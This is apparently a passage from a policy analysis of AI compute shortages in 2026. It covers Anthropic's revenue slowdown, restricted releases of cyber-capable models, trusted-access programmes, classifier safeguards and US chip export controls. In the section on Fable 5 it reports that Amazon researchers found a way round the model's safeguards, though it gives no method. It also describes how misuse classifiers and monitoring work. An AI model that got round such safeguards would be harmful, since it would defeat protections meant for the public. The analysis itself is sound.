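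| Weaker demand | Machines stand idle and Anthropic buys fewer of them. Spending slows among customers of all kinds. |
| Stronger competitors | Rivals' products grow faster. Customers with good alternatives leave first, and growth recovers after Anthropic releases a better model. |

Anthropic could still have been short of capacity in the third quarter, even though its spending on computing rose 78% from the second quarter while its revenue rose 47%. Spending grew faster than the number of machines because much of it went on expensive short-term computing. If Anthropic used no short-term computing in the second quarter, and if such computing cost about one and a half times as much as capacity under long contracts, then capacity and revenue grew at the same rate. Anthropic may also have given many of the new machines to researchers.

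Anthropic's purchases are better evidence against weak demand. The $5.0 billion of short-term computing was a main cause of its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Yet the company expects to use even more of it in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company with idle machines would be unlikely to buy more computing unless its researchers wanted it enough to justify the price.

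The largest customers account for much of the slowdown. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was the same in each of the first two quarters, their spending rose about 6% from the second quarter to the third, while other customers' spending rose 64%. These figures are rough, and the five biggest customers may not have been the same companies throughout.

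Competition best explains this pattern. Hindustan Times reported that Meta and Microsoft had each spent heavily on Anthropic's technology but have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools. Few smaller companies can build their own. Daily use of OpenAI's Codex had also risen tenfold since early August. Thezvi writes that many users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

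Anthropic's price cuts also suggest competition. The company estimates that they reduced its revenue growth from the second quarter to the third by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same use, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown, but Anthropic would have had little reason to make them if it could have sold all its capacity at the old prices. Anthropic says it preserved its margins, so it may have passed on lower costs to keep customers from switching to competitors.

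Some evidence also points to weaker demand. Companies have been watching their AI bills more closely and limiting what their engineers can spend. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Saturation would be hard to reconcile with growth of around 64% in one quarter among customers outside the top five, though that growth was much slower than in the spring. Thezvi mentions claims that use falls in the summer, which would reduce revenue for a few months but matter little in the longer term.

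Results since September don't yet settle the question. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, after the release of Opus 5.5. That is 23% growth in about three months, which is slower than in the spring despite the better model. Even so, $80 billion would exceed investors' year-end forecasts, which they had cut to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

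Some of the slowdown may have been deliberate. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the company has been trying to stop distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's answers, but has not disclosed how much revenue it loses by doing so. If Anthropic blocked many of these customers over the summer, its growth would have slowed even with strong demand and no new competition.

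A lack of capacity can also help competitors. In Anthropic's accounts, a customer who left because of outages, as Retool's founder did, looks the same as one who left for a better model. More capacity for customers in the spring might therefore have reduced losses to rivals in the summer, but taking it from research might have delayed Opus 5.5.

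## Restricted release of models when capacity is scarce

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access to only about 50 organisations. Most customers could not buy access at any price. Anthropic said the model was too good at breaking into software for a general release, but critics suspected that the real reason was a shortage of machines to run it. Outsiders struggle to tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic would refuse these customers access either way.

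A restricted release makes a model, or one version of it, available only to approved users, so that others can't misuse it. A provider that rations access, by contrast, would serve every customer if it had enough machines.

| | Restricted release | Rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent misuse | Share out scarce capacity |
| Who gets access | Users with a verified identity and an approved purpose | Customers who pay more, order more or wait |
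| What would end it | Better safeguards or better checks on users | More capacity or less demand |

If a customer offered to supply the accelerators, a company restricting a model only because it lacked capacity would accept, but a company worried about misuse would still ask who the customer was and what they planned to do with the model.

### How trusted-access programmes work

Developers usually admit approved users through a trusted-access programme. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026 and began expanding it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Approved uses include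 security education, defensive programming and research into software flaws.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. For example, if a security team wants to check that it has fixed a published flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. Verified defenders get a version that writes the code for testing but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the code against a live website, so OpenAI gives it to fewer customers, with stronger identity checks and closer monitoring.

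Monitoring requires the developer to see what customers are doing. OpenAI may therefore limit its most permissive models for customers with zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or answers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI expects to give more people access to GPT-5.5-Cyber as it gets better at verifying users, limiting them to agreed purposes and detecting misuse. It does not mention capacity as a condition. The model is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 rather than much more capable, so it probably needs about as much computing capacity to run. A shortage of machines would therefore be a poor explanation for keeping it from customers who can already use GPT-5.5.

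In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. It was the first of OpenAI's cyber models to get the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity risk, up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to everyone it had already approved for advanced work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems.

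Google has been a partner in Anthropic's programme and is helping Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft write a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Google was rationing Gemini when it refused part of Meta's order, since Meta was already a customer and the dispute was over quantity.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

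Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Under the terms of access, partners could use it only for cybersecurity. The restriction was voluntary, since Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it.

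On June 2nd Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released two versions of a new model. It offered Fable 5, which has safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards removed, to its existing partners.

| Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million input/output tokens |
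|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | $25/$125 |
| Fable 5, June | Everyone | $10/$50 |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing partners | $10/$50 |
| Fable 5.2, November | Everyone | $8/$40 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted organisations | $8/$40 |

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The classifiers also looked for distillation, which is as much a commercial threat to Anthropic as a safety problem.

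### The case that Mythos was really short of machines

OpenAI told its investors that a lack of computing power explained the delay to Mythos, according to Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI is a rival with an interest in making Anthropic look weak, but its argument is worth testing. It has three premises:

1. Mythos was very expensive to run.
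2. Anthropic didn't have enough capacity to offer it widely.
3. With enough capacity, Anthropic would have released it widely in April.

There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. The Decoder quoted Anthropic as writing that it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Its price, five times that of Opus 4.8 per token, also suggests that it was expensive to run. Anthropic later released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to everyone at twice the price of Opus 4.8 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That was 60% less than the price of Mythos Preview.

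Whether Anthropic had the capacity to release Mythos widely depends on what "widely" means. Given its outages and peak-hour limits that spring, the company probably could not have served a compute-intensive new model to all its customers. Adding a few dozen organisations would have required much less capacity. Around the end of April the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more, bringing the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security, but they also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, as reported in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

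Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Both this and its later statement to investors that it had consistently been short of computing can be true if the reply was only about the 70 organisations. The $100 million in credits is no more than about $2 million for each of the first 50 partners. If 70 more used that much each, they would add $140 million of use at list prices. Even if Mythos cost Anthropic its full list price to run, that would be only 6% of the $2.38 billion it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of the year. This estimate is rough, because partners could have used far more than their credits, but it suggests that Anthropic could afford the expansion.

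The third premise is the weakest. A company that is short of machines has to limit how much customers use, but it can still let anyone buy. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to the highest bidders for any legal purpose. Instead it chose organisations that maintain important software, gave them credits and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The publicity may have been worth the cost of the credits, but a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted the model to cybersecurity.

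Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 is a useful comparison because this time the company openly said capacity was a problem. It made the model fully available on its API, but subscribers could use it within their plans only until June 22nd. After that, they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity. So when Anthropic had safeguards it trusted but too few machines, it sold the model to anyone who would pay per token, which it had not done in April.

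The timing of the June release is harder to interpret. On June 2nd Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 seven days later, while the machines it had rented at Colossus 1 were coming into service. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that new computing deals made the release possible.

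Anthropic's head of product for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. On June 2nd it was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it seems to have settled for less precise ones. Those it launched deliberately blocked many harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. This compromise would explain how Anthropic could release the model so soon after calling the problem unsolved.

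Anthropic needed both adequate safeguards and enough capacity to release Mythos Preview widely, and in April it probably had neither. It would not have sold the model to everyone just because it had more machines. Even with better safeguards, it might still have lacked the capacity to do so at a price many customers would pay.

### One model, two levels of access

The November release is much harder to explain by a lack of capacity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. They also cost the same per token. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, including individual subscribers, while Mythos 5.2, which has weaker safeguards, is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

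Keeping a customer out of Mythos 5.2 therefore saves almost no capacity, because the same customer can send as many requests to Fable 5.2. Anthropic does save some capacity when Fable's classifiers pass a request to a cheaper model. At the June launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5. If running costs are proportional to prices, passing on 5% of all the work would have saved at most 2.5% of the cost of running Fable, which is too little to justify designing a vetting programme.

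The safeguards also make little difference to most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A restriction meant to save computing capacity would not target the few subjects where a model is most dangerous. Anthropic made the same split in September, releasing Fable 5.1 generally and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

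This is strong evidence about November, but it doesn't rule out that capacity mattered in April, when Anthropic had no version with strong enough safeguards to offer. It also doesn't prove that safety was the only motive. Vetting can please a government or attract valuable customers too, though only by controlling who uses the model.

The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had little to do with scarce computing capacity. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the model to roughly 20 customers, and the company did so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government lifted the restriction after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released it broadly on July 9th, less than two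 weeks after announcing the limit. The company had said from the start that it would have preferred a different kind of release.

On June 12th the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the government had lifted the order on June 30th.

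Fable 5 returned the next day without the limit on nationality, but subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after July 7th they needed credits to use it. This looks like rationing, since Anthropic had given capacity as the reason for similar limits three weeks earlier.

### How a shortage changes the choice to restrict

Restricting a model costs a developer less when capacity is scarce. Suppose an accelerator earns $10 an hour running a new model and $8 running an old one. If customers are waiting to use the old model, restricting the new one costs the developer $2 an hour. If the accelerator would otherwise be idle, the developer loses almost $10 an hour. Either loss could be larger if customers leave for a rival with a better model. Developers therefore have less reason to resist restrictions when they are sold out, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic restricted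 Mythos because doing so was cheap.

Scarcity also makes it harder to know why an organisation was refused access. The White House cited both security and computing capacity in opposing the 70 new organisations. One source feared that wider use would leave too little computing for the government's own work with Mythos, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. About a month later Anthropic admitted twice as many organisations as it had first proposed. By then it had rented Colossus 1 and spent weeks in talks with the government, so either the extra capacity or the talks could have removed the obstacle. A waiting organisation would not have known whether to improve its security or wait for more machines.

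Safeguards also use computing capacity. Anthropic's account of the safeguards doesn't say how much, but if classifiers needed, for example, 2% as much computing as the model they check, a company running that model on 100,000 accelerators would need another 2,000 for the classifiers. Passing flagged requests to models that need less computing saves capacity, perhaps by a similar amount, so the net effect could be a gain or a loss.

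After the June suspension, Anthropic promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. How much this slowed Anthropic's other work is unknown.

### Whether restrictions would outlast the shortage

If capacity became plentiful, restricting a model would cost its developer more in lost sales. Competition would add to the pressure to release it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If that happened, a developer that still restricted its model would be giving up revenue to withhold skills that attackers could get elsewhere.

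Events in 2026 suggest that some restrictions would remain if the shortage ended. The price of Anthropic's Mythos models fell by 68% between April and November, and the company added a great deal of capacity, yet it continued to vet users. OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Cyber restricted and rated it as more dangerous than its predecessor. But Anthropic was still short of machines that autumn, so no one has yet seen what it would do with spare capacity.

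Restrictions are more likely to change form than to disappear. Anthropic has moved from keeping a whole model closed to blocking particular uses of it. By November, security teams could also apply for the more permissive version through a standing programme instead of waiting for an invitation. Both changes let Anthropic sell more without giving everyone the same abilities, but they depend on accurate classifiers and identity checks, which more AI chips would do little to improve.

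### Who goes without access

The early programme left out most people who defend software. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time, or about one in 1,000 even if only 200,000 needed it.

The partners' work also protects people without access to the model, because a fix to widely used software reaches everyone who installs it. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic said the main difficulty had become checking, reporting and fixing them, so giving the model to more people who only searched for flaws might have added to the backlog.

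OpenAI's programme admitted far more people, but an independent researcher may still find it harder than a large company to prove that a test is authorised. Customers who can't let a provider store their data may be unable to use the most permissive models. Anthropic is developing a system that would run its safety checks on data stored by the customer, which should help some of these customers.

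Harmless users of the general models also get worse service. When Fable 5 launched, biologists got answers from an older model to most of their biology questions, though Anthropic later reduced these false alarms. The classifier it added to end the June suspension flagged routine programming requests more often than before.

Government restrictions can exclude people for reasons other than their own conduct. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes OpenAI's complaint that the process for GPT-5.6 kept the company's best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The order on Fable 5 was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off everyone for more than two weeks. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. Anthropic later found that several weaker models that were still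 available to everyone could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's tests.

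## Export controls on chips when chips are scarce

The American government also restricts who can buy accelerators. In December 2026 companies needed a licence to sell advanced ones to China, and the best model with a realistic chance of approval was Nvidia's H200, launched in 2024. A rule that took effect in November extended licensing to many data centres outside the United States that rent accelerators to Chinese companies. The controls are mainly meant to slow China's progress in AI. During a shortage, supporters can also argue that each chip kept out of China leaves one more for an American buyer. That depends on what limits the supply of chips and whether the buyer has the electricity to run them.

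### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences. An exporter describes the chips, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. It reviews some sales under a presumption of denial, which means the application will almost certainly fail, and judges others case by case. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that even before November exporters needed licences to sell to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent company.

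| Sale | How BIS treats applications in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell and newer chips to China | Presumption of denial |
| H200s and similar or weaker chips, shipped from the United States to China | Case by case, with conditions on American supply |
| Advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Case by case, with an exemption for American companies |
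| Advanced chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Case by case |

BIS added the five named countries in November because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. Sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

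The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration had stopped enforcing it in May 2025 without replacing it. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who supports strict controls, told the Senate that this had apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy servers full of Blackwell chips for months. On May 31st 2026 BIS said that such sales needed a licence.

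Congress may soon tighten export controls further. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on December 3rd the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

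### Renting chips remotely

A Chinese company can use an accelerator without importing it by renting time over the internet on a machine in another country. American controls did little to prevent this before November.

Exporters now need a licence when they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, or certain other countries, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting chips among them.

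The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. An operator that later starts providing this much computing to Chinese companies needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the company files a report.

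The rule still allows smaller rentals without a licence. But 750 chips is less than 1% of the 110,000 that Google agreed to rent from SpaceX, and far too few to train a leading model.

BIS still licenses the chips rather than their rental. Feith says that Chinese companies also rent computing in Virginia. Those chips have never left the United States, so an export rule would not seem to cover them. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly.

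### The January rule on H200s

Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Three of its conditions concern American supply:

- Exports must not delay any American order for any of the company's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
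- Exports must not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- The total computing power of a model exported to China must not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for domestic use since its launch.

An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

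The 50% cap is based on all chips of that model delivered to American customers since launch, so it barely reflects scarcity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them (1.7 million) to American customers. The cap would therefore be 850,000 chips, however long Americans were waiting for newer ones.

The ban on delays does depend on scarcity. It covers orders for all of a company's advanced chips, so an H200 export that delayed an American order for Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, would violate it. A strict reading could stop most exports in a year when Nvidia had a large backlog. But the allowance for normal lead times greatly weakens the ban. If customers normally wait 40 weeks and exports lengthen the wait for a particular order from 30 weeks to 40, the exporter can argue that nobody waited longer than normal.

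The condition on foundries covers processors but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other companies make and which was the scarcest part of an accelerator in 2026. An exporter could leave TSMC's output for American customers unchanged and still use memory needed to fill an American order.

Exporters certify all this themselves, though BIS says it will routinely check. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) argues that the guidelines are tough but their enforcement is weak. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the rule "strategically incoherent" because it describes the exports as a serious security risk while creating a way to approve them.

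Beijing seems to have limited H200 sales more than these conditions did. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to October 25th, then said it had stopped shipping these chips but did not explain why.

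The two figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, and renting out an H200 at late November's rate of $6.53 an hour could bring in that much in under a month. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales in that quarter, or the count is too high.

### Proposals for first refusal

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its defence bill in October 2025, would have given American buyers a right of first refusal. To get an export licence, chipmakers would have had to offer their products to those buyers first. According to Mondaq's *“America First” For AI Chips*, an exporter would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests, did not expect the export to create one, and was not offering foreign customers better terms.

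In a shortage, the backlog condition would work almost like a ban, because an exporter could not truthfully certify that it had no backlog while any American request was waiting. Over-ordering could keep the backlog, and therefore the restriction, in place even after everyone had the capacity they needed.

Congress dropped the measure from the final defence law (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with support from the White House. Yet around the same time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025). He told senators much the same on December 3rd 2026. Jim Banks, the Republican who had championed the bill, responded by accusing Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat it. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details.

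As Eastland describes them, the three bills now before Congress contain no right of first refusal. Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Blackwell-class chips from China, but Americans would still compete with buyers from everywhere else. The closest equivalent in force is the January rule's ban on delaying American orders, which applies only to chips up to about the level of the H200.

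### When an export leaves Americans with one chip fewer

The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes the most precise argument that exports reduce American supply. It estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both chips use the same type of memory stack. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 has more than twice the processing performance of an H200, IFP calculates that for each H200 it exports, the United States gives up 1.7 times that chip's performance.

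The argument assumes that total output is fixed. This is roughly true for a year or two, since memory makers have already sold most of what they can make. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) concluded that extra Chinese demand competes directly with demand from existing customers when supply is short. Over a longer period, Chinese orders could lead suppliers to build more factories, but the effect would probably be small because suppliers already have far more orders than they can fill and are expanding cautiously for other reasons.

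The investment bank Jefferies forecast that November's rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect on revenue because so many customers were waiting for Vera Rubin and other advanced chips. She had good reason to reassure investors, but if she is right, other customers, not all of them American, will in the near term buy every chip that Nvidia can't sell to the data centres affected by the rule.

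Older chips sold abroad may not need the same scarce inputs as the newest chips that Americans want. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell B200 come from the same generation of TSMC's factories, but Vera Rubin uses the newer 3nm process. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the H200 and Vera Rubin have separate supply chains, so Nvidia has no practical way to shift production between them. If so, once Nvidia has moved on from Blackwell, stopping H200 exports would do little for Americans who want the newest chips.

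Events in March suggest that the separation isn't complete. According to Reuters, which could not verify the story, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin. All About Industries quotes the Financial Times' source as saying that Nvidia needed to move on "especially when there is a supply shortage of the more advanced products". Later that month Nvidia restarted production after receiving Chinese orders, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The H200's 4nm production line can't simply switch to Vera Rubin's 3nm chips, but both products need advanced packaging and memory from the same few companies, so some of the capacity may be transferable.

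Even an export that uses no scarce inputs can leave Americans with fewer chips, because they may want the older chips too. The price of renting an H200 more than tripled between March and late November. The memory and packaging for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had already been used, but American companies would gladly have rented those chips.

A shortage of power is the other possible obstacle. In November 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he might have chips he couldn't plug in. At that point Microsoft could not have used another chip until its next building opened, so exporting one would not have reduced its capacity before then. A single company is more often in this position than the whole country is. By spring 2026 many American data centres were short of chips and could have used any that Microsoft could not. American companies can also install chips abroad, including in the five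 countries that BIS added in November.

We can put these conditions into IFP's calculation. Let *a* be the share of an exported H200's memory that would otherwise have gone into B200s, *b* the share of those B200s that Americans would have bought, and *c* the share they could have powered. Then

American loss per exported H200 = 1.7 × *a* × *b* × *c*,

measured in H200s. If Americans buy 85% of the B200s, as CNAS assumes for the H200, and the other two shares are 100%, the loss is about 1.4. If only half of the memory would have gone into B200s and Americans could power 90% of theirs, the loss falls to 0.65. The United States loses more computing than China gains only if *a* × *b* × *c* is above about 0.59. That was plausible in early 2026, when Nvidia was still making Blackwell chips in large numbers, but it becomes less likely as production moves to Vera Rubin.

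### How short of computing China is

Chinese chip production is growing quickly from a low level. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). But Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, a year of Huawei's output at this pace would have the computing power of roughly 140,000–230,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

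IFP's estimates, which Feith cites, are slightly lower, at 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. On either calculation, Huawei's output would be about 1–3% of the American total. China's share is somewhat higher because other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips.

Smuggling has probably added more than this. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing, implying a total of roughly two million. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports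 that Huang told senators on December 3rd he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. That week Nvidia said it would require specialist AI clouds outside the United States to use software that can track its chips' location.

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* found similar admissions in official media, including a People's Daily interview about how hard it was to train trillion-parameter models on the chips China could legally import. The Fox Business headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* suggests that Huang has argued the opposite.

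Both sides have something to gain from their statements, since Chinese companies want subsidies and better chips, while Huang wants permission to sell. Smuggling is stronger evidence of a shortage than these statements, because buyers who could get enough good chips legally would have little reason to pay middlemen and risk being cut off. But Beijing has refused to let in H200s, which shows that it would accept a worse shortage for now to help Chinese chipmakers.

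### Getting more from less computing

Chinese developers can partly make up for having fewer chips through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. This saves computing because the stronger model's developer has already done the experiments and training needed to produce good answers. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing such a model.

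Distillation also lets a Chinese company use accelerators in an American data centre without importing or renting them. During a shortage, its requests to the American model take up capacity that the developer could have sold to other customers. November's rule does not seem to prevent this, because the Chinese company is buying the model's answers and doesn't control the machines.

Feith calls distillation mass theft of intellectual property, while Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. In November Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the American official is right, controls on chips will do less to slow China than controls on access to models would. The more Chinese developers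 owe to their own research, the less difference blocking distillation will make.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also save computing. A Chinese company can build on a model that another company has released instead of training one from scratch. A developer short of accelerators can also win users abroad, including in the United States, by letting them run its model on their own machines, though it usually earns less than it would by selling access.

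Neither method removes the need for chips. A distilled model still needs accelerators to answer each request, so a company that copies a leading model cheaply may not have enough to serve many customers. Chip controls may therefore limit the use of AI in China more than they limit the quality of its best models.

### The arguments over controls

Supporters of controls base their case mainly on China's low output of advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country needs both good chips and very large numbers of them. On this view, H200 exports would help China a great deal. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so an allowance of 850,000 H200s would have increased China's roughly two million H100-equivalents by more than 40%. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2025)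 argued that the number of H200s sold would matter more than the decision to sell them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips without slowing China down. He said this before meeting Republican senators in December 2025, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. He also says that exports bring in tax revenue and encourage other countries to build on American technology. The best evidence for his view is Huawei's growth and the fall in China's share of Nvidia's revenue, from 26% in 2021 to under 8% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, agrees that the controls have sped up Chinese innovation.

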